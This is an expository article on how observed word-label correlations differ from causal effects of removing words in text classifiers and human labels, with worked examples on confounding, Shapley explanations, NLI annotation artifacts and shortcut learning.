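# Observing a word versus removing it: conditional probabilities and causal effects in language models

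## Two questions about a word: what it predicts and what it changes

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Researchers can measure how much a word matters to the result in two ways. They can look at the scores of texts that contain the word, which gives a conditional probability or conditional mean. Or they can add or remove the word, run the classifier again and measure how the score changes, which gives a causal effect. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same word and classifier.

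Take a classifier for restaurant reviews whose output is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the review is positive. It gives 0.9 to every review with words of praise in it and 0.1 to every other review. Nothing else in the text has any influence on the score, and that includes the word "festival". Now take 200 reviews, 100 with the word "festival" and 100 without. Of the 100 with it, 80 contain praise. Of the 100 without it, 40 do. The mean scores are

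$$\text{with "festival":}\quad 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

$$\text{without "festival":}\quad 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

Reviews with "festival" therefore score 0.32 higher on average, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. But if someone deletes "festival" from all 100 reviews and runs the classifier again, no score changes. The 0.32 is the observed difference (some papers write CONEXP), and the effect of the deletion is zero.

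### Language models, classifiers and representations

Most current text classifiers are built on a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words. To make a prediction, the network computes a long list of numbers for the text, called its representation. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), a method for measuring what drives a classifier's decisions, writes the classifier as $f(\phi(X))$, where $X$ is the text, $\phi(X)$ is its representation, and $f$ is a smaller component that turns the representation into a probability for each category. A developer trains $f$ on labeled texts. With a large language model, the developer can skip this training, describe the task in a written instruction, with or without a few examples, and use the model's answer as the label. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for explanations of language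 models, includes both kinds of classifier.

After training, either kind is a fixed function from texts to scores, unless it picks its answers partly at random. Anyone with access can run it on any text, including texts nobody would write.

### Conditioning and intervention

Conditioning means looking only at the cases that already have some property and measuring how often an outcome occurs among them. Let $X = 1$ if a review contains "festival" and $X = 0$ if it does not, and let $Y$ be the classifier's score. Then 0.74 is the conditional mean $E[Y \mid X = 1]$. Similarly, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability distribution of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$.

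An intervention sets $X$ from outside. The standard notation for this, $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and its definition needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable gets its value from its causes and from random background factors. For the reviews, some story has to account for the fact that "festival" and praise turn up together. Suppose that the town holds a food festival for one week each year, and that restaurants cook their best dishes that week. Let $Z = 1$ if the customer came during festival week and $R = 1$ if the review contains praise. The equations are

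$$Z = u_Z, \qquad X = f_X(Z, u_X), \qquad R = f_R(Z, u_R), \qquad Y = 0.1 + 0.8\,R$$

where each $u$ stands for everything else that bears on that variable, such as the customer's mood or habits of writing. The festival week $Z$ is a confounder: it influences both the presence of the word and the rest of the review, so that the two occur together although neither causes the other. These counts fit the story and reproduce the original figures:

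| | Festival-week visits | Other visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with "festival" | 75, of which 75 contain praise | 25, of which 5 contain praise |
| Reviews without "festival" | 25, of which 25 contain praise | 75, of which 15 contain praise |

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines $do(X = x)$ as an operation on the equations. Strike out the equation for $X$, write the constant $x$ in its place and leave all the other equations alone. The distribution of $Y$ in the altered model is $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. With $X$ set to 0, no review contains "festival", but customers in festival week still eat well and still write praise. There is praise in 120 of the 200 reviews, as before, and the mean score is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. With $X$ set to 1, it is again 0.58. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two means,

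$$\text{ATE} = E[Y \mid do(X = 1)] - E[Y \mid do(X = 0)] = 0.58 - 0.58 = 0.$$

When the "treatment" is a concept in a text and the outcome is a model's output, researchers call this quantity the causal concept effect. For a classifier with more than two categories, it is a list of differences, one per category. LIBERTy keeps the whole list, while CausaLM adds up the absolute values, which gives the size of the effect but not its direction. In CausaLM's measure, a shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) counts as 0.6.

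Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, explain the operation with an example in which the weather influences the forecast, and both influence whether an employee takes an umbrella to work. Seeing a forecast of sun is a reason to expect a dry day. But $do(\text{Forecast} = \text{sun})$ means forcing the weather station to announce sun regardless of the weather. People may still leave their umbrellas at home because of the announcement, but it no longer gives any information about whether it will rain.

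The effect depends on which variable the intervention sets. If every customer came in festival week, $do(Z = 1)$, all the reviews would contain praise and the mean score would be 0.9. If none did, the mean would be $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. The week of the visit thus has an average effect of 0.64 on the score, while the word used to report the visit has none.

Sometimes an analyst can recover an interventional quantity from observed cases alone. If $Z$ is on record for each review, the formula is

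$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,P(Z = z).$$

For festival-week visits, the mean score is 0.9 whether or not the review contains "festival". For other visits, it is 0.26 either way. Averaging over the two groups gives 0.58 with or without the word, so the spurious difference of 0.32 disappears. The method fails if every festival-week review contains "festival", because that group then has no reviews without the word for comparison. It also depends on knowing that $Z$ is the right variable to adjust for, which can't be determined from the reviews alone, however many there are. Pearl makes the general point that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases doesn't show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Any causal conclusion from observed data needs at least one causal assumption from outside the data.

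### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual concerns a single case. Pearl defines the value $Y$ would have had if $X$ had been $x$ as the solution for $Y$ in the altered equations, with the background factors $u$ kept at their actual values. Take the review "We came for the festival and the noodles were superb." If the word "festival" had been missing, the visit, the noodles and the praise would have been the same, and so would the score of 0.9. It is less obvious what would have happened if the customer had come in another week. The equations for $X$ and $R$ both have to be solved again with the new $Z$ and the old $u_X$ and $u_R$, and whether the review would still say "superb" depends on whether this customer also praises ordinary noodles.

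LIBERTy carries out this computation on artificial texts. Toker and colleagues specify a causal model of, for example, job applications, change one concept, recompute whatever depends on it, and have a language model write the new version. They keep the noise the same, including the writer's invented persona and the document template. The new text is a textual counterfactual, and the classifier's output on it is a prediction counterfactual. The difference between that output and the original score is the effect for that one text.

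Averages can hide such individual effects. When "festival" is present, a different classifier might add 0.2 to its output for half the reviews and subtract 0.2 for the other half. Its average treatment effect would also be zero, although the word would change the output for every review.

### Why a fixed function still leaves a gap

Most causal research is difficult because nobody can see the outcome for the same case both with and without the supposed cause. In their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give the example of an online forum where posts with a female icon beside the author's name get fewer "likes". Those posts may also differ from the others in topic or in how experienced their authors are, and the forum cannot publish the same post at the same moment with the other icon. Unless it assigns icons at random, it has to rely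 on assumptions to estimate the icon's effect.

A classifier does not have this problem. The survey notes that the causal system here is the predictor itself, which a researcher can run on both versions of a text. Correlation and causation can still differ, which may seem odd because the output of the function $f$ depends only on the input text. If all the other words are the same, $f$ gives the same output whether a researcher finds "festival" in a review or types it in.

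The gap comes from the averaging. Write a review as a pair $(x, r)$, where $x$ records whether "festival" is present and $r$ is the rest of the text. Then

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_r f(x, r)\,P(r \mid x), \qquad E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_r f(x, r)\,P(r).$$

The function $f$ is identical in both formulas and only the weights differ. The conditional mean averages over the texts that usually surround the word. The interventional mean averages over all texts, whether or not the word usually occurs in them. A line of algebra splits the observed difference accordingly:

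$$E[Y \mid X{=}1] - E[Y \mid X{=}0] = \sum_r [f(1,r) - f(0,r)]\,P(r \mid 1) + \sum_r f(0,r)\,[P(r \mid 1) - P(r \mid 0)]$$

The first sum is the mean change from deleting the word in the reviews that contain it. For "festival" it is zero. The second sum measures how the surrounding text differs between reviews with the word and reviews without it, and it comes to $0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.4) + 0.1 \times (0.2 - 0.6) = 0.32$, the entire observed difference. The two sums can also have opposite signs and cancel, which produces an effect without a correlation. The average treatment effect differs from the first sum because it also includes the effect of inserting the word into reviews that lack it.

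*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between observing an input and setting it with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1, with probability 1/2 each. Observing $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because $x_1$ must then be 1 too. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2, because $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. The function $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ depends on $x_2$ but not on $x_1$, yet it matches $f$ on every input that occurs, so the two functions can be distinguished only on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

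The example is a problem for a popular family of explanation methods based on Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. These methods reveal the inputs in every possible order and average the change that each one brings. For the input (1, 1) with conditional means, revealing $x_2$ first moves the expectation from 1/2 to 1, and revealing it second changes nothing, so $x_2$ gets a credit of 1/4 for an output it cannot affect. With interventional means it gets zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. They also note that the widely used software package SHAP computed this version, but only as an approximation to the conditional formula that had been used to justify it.

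Not everyone accepts that there is one right version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which some researchers see it as an advantage that an input can get credit as a proxy for another. The paper finds drawbacks to both versions. Conditional values require an additional model of how the inputs are related, while interventional values require running $f$ on combinations of inputs that may never occur in practice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. For applicants who want a different decision from a model, interventional values were the better guide to changing its prediction. For biologists looking for real relationships in gene-activity data, conditional values identified more of the true features when the model was sparse, meaning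 it used only a few of many correlated inputs.

The same seems true of the reviews. The 0.32 is useful to a restaurant owner who wants to find favourable reviews by keyword, but it is not evidence that the classifier is biased towards festivals. Anyone who suspects such a bias should look at the zero instead. Readers of such explanations often do not know which number they have. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign credit to inputs, observe that most of these methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that the associations become causal only under assumptions that papers rarely state. The conditional and interventional versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which the words of a text never are. Feder and colleagues built three datasets for CausaLM that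 include counterfactual versions of the texts, to measure the causal effect in text classifiers.

### The reader's label and the model's label

So far $Y$ has been the classifier's score. But a review can also have a label from a person, and the same two questions arise about that label. This makes four quantities, which are easy to mix up:

| | Observing the word | Removing the word |
|---|---|---|
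| Label from a person | How often do people call reviews with "festival" positive? | Would people change their label if the word were gone? |
| Label from the model | How high do reviews with "festival" score? | Would the score change if the word were gone? |

Most people would call the one-line review "The whole evening felt like a festival" positive, but without the last word they could not tell. The classifier scores it 0.1 with or without that word, since the review contains no word of praise. The word therefore affects the human label but not the model's. The opposite happens in a second example from the survey by Feder and colleagues, in which a classifier reads doctors' notes from several hospitals and predicts the diagnosis. Hospitals differ in how common the illness is and in how they format their notes, and the classifier puts weight on formatting marks. Deleting a mark can change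 the prediction but not whether the patient is ill.

The hospital case also shows that a human label may come before the text or after it. The doctor reaches a diagnosis and then writes the note, so editing the note doesn't change the diagnosis. A moderator reads a post before deciding whether it is offensive, so editing the post may well change the decision. In either case, an experiment on the classifier measures only the classifier's behavior. Janzing and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they define $Y$ as what the algorithm computes, not a fact about the things it is applied to.

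### Deleting, replacing and removing information

"Taking the word out" can mean several operations, and they need not give the same result.

Deletion removes the word and closes the gap. Replacement puts another word in its place, so the outcome depends on the substitute. Replacing "festival" with "weekend" changes none of the 200 reviews' scores, but replacing it with "superb" would raise some from 0.1 to 0.9. For a human reader, changing the phrase to "felt like a funeral" would alter the meaning of the review. Causal inference requires consistency, which means that a treatment should not have several unrecorded versions with different outcomes. The survey gives the example of a forum where female icons are sometimes red and sometimes blue, and the colour affects the number of likes but was not recorded. "Without the word" is also such a treatment until the researcher specifies what takes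 the word's place.

Removing all information about a concept takes much more than deleting the word for it. A review without the word "festival" may still mention the parade, the stalls and the crowds in the square. Feder and colleagues note in CausaLM that if a politician's name is deleted from a news article, a classifier can probably still work out who the article is about. Similarly, they say that deleting adjectives measures the effect of those particular words, but that the attitude they express is also conveyed by other parts of the text. To remove a concept completely, a researcher has to rewrite the whole text or alter the model's representation until nothing in it reveals the concept.

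Of the 120 restaurant reviews with praise, 100 come from festival week, and every review without praise comes from some other week. Praise is therefore strong evidence that the customer came during festival week, so removing all information about festival week would also remove information about praise. The classifier's scores would then change, even though it gives no weight to the festival. This is why CausaLM, when it removes one concept from a representation, also trains the model to preserve chosen other concepts that tend to occur with it.

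## What counts of words and labels can show

The easiest way to study how words relate to labels is to count how often each label occurs among the texts that contain a given word, because this doesn't require running a model. The counts give $P(Y \mid X = 1)$, where $Y$ is now the label a person assigned, not the classifier's score.

Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A premise might be "Two women are hiking in the wilderness". For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, paid workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, so each label makes up about a third of the data. Individual words are spread much less evenly across the labels. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*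 (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that in part of the corpus "Nobody" appears 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" appears 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. The photos mostly show people doing things, so a worker who needs a false caption can write that the person is asleep. A program can use these patterns to predict the label without reading the premise. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 72% accuracy from the hypotheses alone, where guessing gives about 33%.

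### Should a single word be informative at all?

Few people would defend "sleeping" as evidence of a contradiction, but "amazing" in a film review is a harder case because reviewers do use it for praise. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) treat the two words alike in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means $P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. They argue that a competent speaker doesn't judge a review by "amazing" alone, because meaning depends on how words combine and the word can appear in negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentences. A system that relies on the single word has learned a fact about reviewers, namely how often they use it. On this view, every correlation between one word and the label is spurious.

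Gardner and colleagues restrict this claim to tests of language understanding. They grant that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word "amazing". In a reply, Jacob Eisenstein disputed that being informative makes a word spurious. Wang and Culotta (2020) had already drawn the distinction differently in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. By that definition "wonderful" is genuine and "Spielberg" is spurious, even if both occur in positive reviews equally often, so counts can identify candidate words but can't show which are genuine.

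### Why more data does not remove the bias

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how a dataset departs from the ideal. An annotator draws examples from an unbiased source, in which a word occurs with frequency $f$ and half of the texts that contain it are positive. If a text has the word and a negative label, the annotator rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Gardner and colleagues suggest that human bias often produces data that looks as if it were collected this way, but they don't suggest that annotators actually follow this procedure.

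Write $x$ for the presence of the word and $y$ for a positive label. A draw yields a positive text with the word with probability $f/2$. With probability $fr/2$ the annotator rejects the draw and the process starts over. Therefore

$$P(x, y) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,P(x, y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(x, y) = \frac{f}{2 - fr}.$$

For texts with the word and either label, the same reasoning gives

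$$P(x) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,P(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(x) = \frac{f(2 - r)}{2 - fr}.$$

Dividing one by the other leaves

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The word's frequency cancels out, so the result holds for rare and common words. The probability is 0.5 when $r = 0$, 0.67 when $r = 0.5$, and 1 when $r = 1$. For example, when $r = 0.5$, the annotator draws 1,000 texts with "amazing", of which 500 are negative, and throws out 250 of the negative ones. Of the 750 texts that remain, 500 are positive.

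Collecting more data in the same way brings the observed share closer to $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the share will usually fall within 0.09 of 0.67 in 100 texts containing the word, and within 0.01 of 0.67 in 10,000. The extra data does not move it toward 0.5. More data also makes small biases detectable. A rejection rate of 0.05 moves the probability only to 0.513, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance in 100 texts but is clear in 100,000.

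More annotators help if their habits differ, because the habits then partly average out, but not if the instructions or the source material push everyone the same way. Datasets written by a single language model may be worse in this respect, since there are no other writers whose habits could offset the model's. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "swimming" occurs more than 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the three machine-written datasets.

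### A test for every word

To find the words that depart from the ideal, Gardner and colleagues compute for each word and label

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, 1/3 for SNLI. They ran the test on all of the roughly 28,000 words in the corpus. With that many tests, some words would look biased by luck, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate (here 0.01) by the number of tests. A word then needs a $z$ of about 5. For a word that occurs 100 times, this means that at least 57% of its occurrences must have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

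A very large number of words passed. "For" and "to" have the highest $z$-scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These words are common but only slightly associated with their labels. Earlier studies missed many of them because they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, $\log(\hat p / P(y))$, which ignores the word's count $n$. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets the maximum score, so researchers had to set arbitrary cutoffs to exclude such words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) addresses the same problem by weighting the association by the logarithm of the count. The $z$-score grows with the amount of data, so a high value is strong evidence that an association exists, even if the association is small. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis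 on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed.

### From the dataset to the model

These numbers all describe labels that people assigned. A model trained on those labels may or may not learn the same associations. Gardner and colleagues tested two models of the time, ALBERT (trained on SNLI) and RoBERTa (trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset). For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occur at least 20 times. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability that the model assigned to the label.

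| Training data | Label | High-$z$ words minus low-$z$ words, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | +14.7 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | +12.5 |
| SNLI | Neutral | +7.9 |
| RTE | Entailment | +2.2 |

They attribute the small difference on RTE to its size, about a hundredth of SNLI's.

This experiment is an intervention, since the researchers chose the inputs, but it measures a word's influence in an otherwise empty text, unlike any real input. The word "nobody" might push a model towards contradiction when it appears alone but have no effect when the model has two full sentences to compare. Gardner and colleagues chose this design because automatically swapping words in real sentences would have turned most of them into nonsense. They acknowledge that the design may not reflect how a model treats the words in context.

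*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares counts with effects in complete texts. The researchers selected ten surface patterns that occur unusually often with one label in MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI but drawn from more varied sources. A language model edited each pattern out of sample texts without changing how the two sentences relate, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for that label fell. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both models had learned from the same data, so each pattern's odds ratio (the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it) is the same for both. For the three patterns on which the models differ, this ratio is between 3.4 and 8.1. The counts therefore can't explain why one model uses these patterns and the other doesn't.

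The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was a word like "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model met the criteria for using it, but the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The average drop in probability was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words in the hypothesis, which did meet the criteria.

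Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews, where groups of words such as "excellent" or "terrible" had odds ratios of about 5 on average. Removing them had almost no effect in any of 13 tests. Because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, the result shows only that BERT can do without those particular words, not that it ignores the praise or complaint they express.

### When the counts do give the effect

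In one situation the counts predict the effect exactly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a model whose predictions match the probabilities in its training data. They assume that among texts with the same label, a shortcut feature $S$ is independent of the content that bears on the label. Changing the feature from $s'$ to $s$ then shifts the model's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by $\lambda(s) - \lambda(s')$, where

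$$\lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(S = s \mid Y = 1)}{P(S = s \mid Y = 0)}.$$

Suppose a word occurs in 20% of the positive training texts and 10% of the negative ones. Adding the word to a text multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by $(0.2/0.1)/(0.8/0.9) = 2.25$, which equals the odds ratio computed from the counts. A text that the model scores at 0.5 without the word moves to 0.69 with it.

The festival reviews break the independence assumption because festival week brings the word and praise together even among reviews with the same label. If people label 90% of the reviews with praise positive, and 10% of the others, then 74 of the 100 reviews with "festival" are positive, against 42 of the 100 without it, and the odds ratio is 3.9. A classifier that gives a probability of 0.9 to reviews with praise and 0.1 to the others matches these rates exactly, and the word has no effect on its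 output. A table of one word against the label looks much the same whether or not the assumption holds. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the word occurs with the rest of the text.

### Current language models

BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are now mainly of historical interest. They were trained for their task on the same dataset in which researchers had counted the words, so they unsurprisingly learned some of its patterns. A large language model can do the task from a written instruction, so it is less obvious why a benchmark's word counts should be relevant to its answers.

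Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on features such as counts of words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks for large language models. On several benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the right answers well above chance, although they have none of the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Some language models did better on the questions the classifiers got right, but not consistently, and the researchers called their evidence inconclusive. The comparison is also observational, so the questions the classifiers got right may be easier for some other reason.

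Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on new inference questions, using recent Wikipedia text that none of the models could have seen. For 168 of the questions, the hypotheses follow MNLI's instructions and examples, and so tend to contain its usual cues. For another 148, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers then removed whole classes of words and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

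| | MNLI-style questions | Questions without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed from the questions, all eight models did relatively better on the questions with cues. When words like "not" and "never", which carry the cues, were removed, the models did relatively worse on those questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a word-count classifier on MNLI's hypotheses. It gets 54.3% of MNLI right without the premise. Removing the nouns lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the new MNLI-style questions that this classifier could solve than on the others.

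Current models can thus use such cues, at least when other information is missing. They don't need the cues, since they scored between 93% and 98% on intact questions without them. The comparison warrants caution because the two sets of hypotheses differ in other ways, such as length, and because on MNLI itself several of the models showed no consistent advantage on the questions that word counts can solve.

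Counts can also mislead about the size of an effect. Reward models, which score answers to help train language models, learn from pairs of answers in which people chose the one they preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 such pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet when the researchers had a language model rewrite answers with more jargon but otherwise similar content, reward models trained on this data disagreed with human raters on more than half of the resulting pairs. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs rewritten to test lists.

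### Comparing like with like

Researchers can't always edit a text and collect a new label. With labels people gave in the past, they can instead try to adjust the counts to compare texts that are similar apart from the word.

Wang and Culotta do this by matching. For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they take up to five words on either side of it and use BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without $w$, called $s^*$. Labels are $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative, and the estimated effect of the word is the average difference over the $N$ sentences that contain it:

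$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

In film reviews, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair contributes 0. The positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches the negative "it's rare to see a movie that", so this pair contributes 2.

Close matches don't always exist, and some spurious words had estimates as high as genuine ones. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to tell spurious words from genuine ones. Its inputs were the estimate, the closeness of the matches and related measures. It learned from at most a few hundred hand-labeled words. On four datasets its AUC was between 0.657 and 0.823. AUC here is the chance that the classifier rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5.

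They then removed the words that it flagged from simple word-count classifiers for film and book reviews. On sentences where a spurious word is associated with the wrong label, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for book reviews. One example is a negative sentence with "spielberg", which is a useful predictor for as long as his films get good reviews. AUC fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word is associated with the right label. These sentences are more common, so performance on the two groups together slowly declined.

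The method estimates a word's effect on the label a person assigns, but its estimates are only as reliable as its matches. The sentence with "rare" may be negative because of how it continues, which a five-word window might not capture. The method also compares "refreshing" with "rare" rather than with no word at all.

Matching on more of the text creates what statisticians call an overlap problem. No cases without the concept are left for comparison, as in a festival week when every review contains "festival". Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, take the example of whether a polite email gets a faster reply. Topic and writing level could influence both tone and reply, and adjusting for the entire text is meant to account for such influences. But the text also determines whether the email is polite. Given the full text, the probability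 of politeness is 0 or 1, so no rude email has the same text as a polite one.

They avoid this problem by adjusting for less of the information in each text. They train a language model to predict the outcome if the text is polite and the outcome if it is rude. These two predictions should keep the information that helps predict the outcome and drop the information that only indicates tone. Many different texts have nearly the same pair of predictions, and some of them are polite while others are rude, so they can be compared again.

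Gui and Veitch applied the method to consumer complaints about financial companies to estimate how politeness affects the chance of a response within 15 days. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by an estimated 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 23. That interval is probably too narrow, because in simulations with a known true effect, 95% intervals contained that effect only 57% to 87% of the time. The adjusted estimate also depends on the assumption that the text contains everything that influences both tone and response. If some companies are slow to respond and also have politer customers, and nothing in the complaints identifies the company, the estimate is still confounded.

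## Causal models of text: why the two answers can differ in either direction

The estimate for polite complaints depends on an assumption that we can't confirm from the complaints. In an invented language, we don't have to assume anything, because the inventor knows how every sentence and label arises. Eisenstein (2022) used such a language in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show that a word can predict a label without affecting it, or affect a label without predicting it.

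### A small language with known rules

Each sentence has a target ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a linking phrase ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective phrase ("delicious" or "disappointing"). A random process first chooses the target and the sentiment together:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

The number $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, controls how closely target and sentiment are associated. The process then expresses positive sentiment as "is delicious" with probability $\beta_+$ and otherwise as "isn't disappointing". It expresses negative sentiment as "is disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and otherwise as "isn't delicious". Linguists call such a set of rules, each with a probability, a probabilistic grammar.

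An annotator then reads the sentence and labels its sentiment. With $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ for the three parts of the sentence, the causal model is

$$(X_1, X_2, X_3) = f_X(U, N_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(X_2, X_3, N_Y)$$

where $U$ is whatever lies behind the sentence and each $N$ is random noise. The target $X_1$ does not appear in the equation for the label $Y$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the annotator never makes a mistake.

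With $\alpha = 0.6$, 40% of all sentences are positive ones about pizza and 10% are negative ones about pizza. So $P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, and similarly $P(\text{positive} \mid \text{sushi}) = 0.2$. The difference always equals $\alpha$. But swapping the targets never changes a label, since "The pizza isn't delicious" and "The sushi isn't delicious" are both negative. Half of the sentences are therefore positive whether every target is set to pizza or to sushi.

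### An effect without a correlation

Now let $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$. Four endings are equally common:

| Ending | Label | Label without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| is delicious | positive | |
| is disappointing | negative | |
| isn't delicious | negative | positive |
| isn't disappointing | positive | negative |

Half of the sentences with "not" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word alone gives any information about the label, but removing "not" flips the label every time.

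For this to happen, it is not enough that negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences. Suppose that both kinds contain it 10% of the time, so that $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 0.9$. Then "not" still predicts nothing, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. In general,

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{not}) = \frac{1-\beta_+}{(1-\beta_+)+(1-\beta_-)}, \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \text{delicious}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}.$$

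The first is 1/2 when $\beta_+ = \beta_-$, and the second is 1/2 when $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. Both conditions hold only if $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$.

The average treatment effect of "not" is also zero in this example. Removing it makes half of the negated sentences positive and the other half negative, so the changes cancel. The effect of "not" is visible only in single sentences or in subgroups, such as the sentences with "delicious".

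A word or phrase can also have a non-zero average effect without predicting the label, if confounding offsets the effect. Suppose that diners add "we'd come back" only to lukewarm reviews. Readers label lukewarm reviews positive 20% of the time without the remark and 50% of the time with it, and they label warm reviews positive 80% of the time. If the reviews without the remark are half warm and half lukewarm, readers label 50% of them positive. The remark then raises the chance of a positive label by 30 percentage points in every review that contains it, even though reviews with and without it are equally likely to be labeled positive.

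### Why words nearly always predict something

In the toy language, the target predicts sentiment if $\alpha \neq 0$, the linking phrase does if $\beta_+ \neq \beta_-$, and the adjective does if $\beta_+ \neq 1 - \beta_-$. Eisenstein points out that independence becomes less plausible in that order. Someone could collect equal numbers of good and bad reviews of pizza and sushi, but "not" and "delicious" would both be uninformative only if half of all sentences contained a negation. If people say "not good" more readily than "not bad", with $\beta_+ = 0.95$ and $\beta_- = 0.8$, then 20% of sentences with a negation are positive, as are 83% of sentences with a favourable adjective, and nobody would call that a bias in the data. A realistic grammar has far more rules and therefore far more such conditions, so words independent of the label should be extremely rare.

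This is the basis of Eisenstein's reply to Gardner and colleagues, who regard every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. He thinks they attribute too many of these correlations to annotator bias. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the label, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does. In his view, a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation is not enough, and only knowledge of the task can settle which correlated words are harmful.

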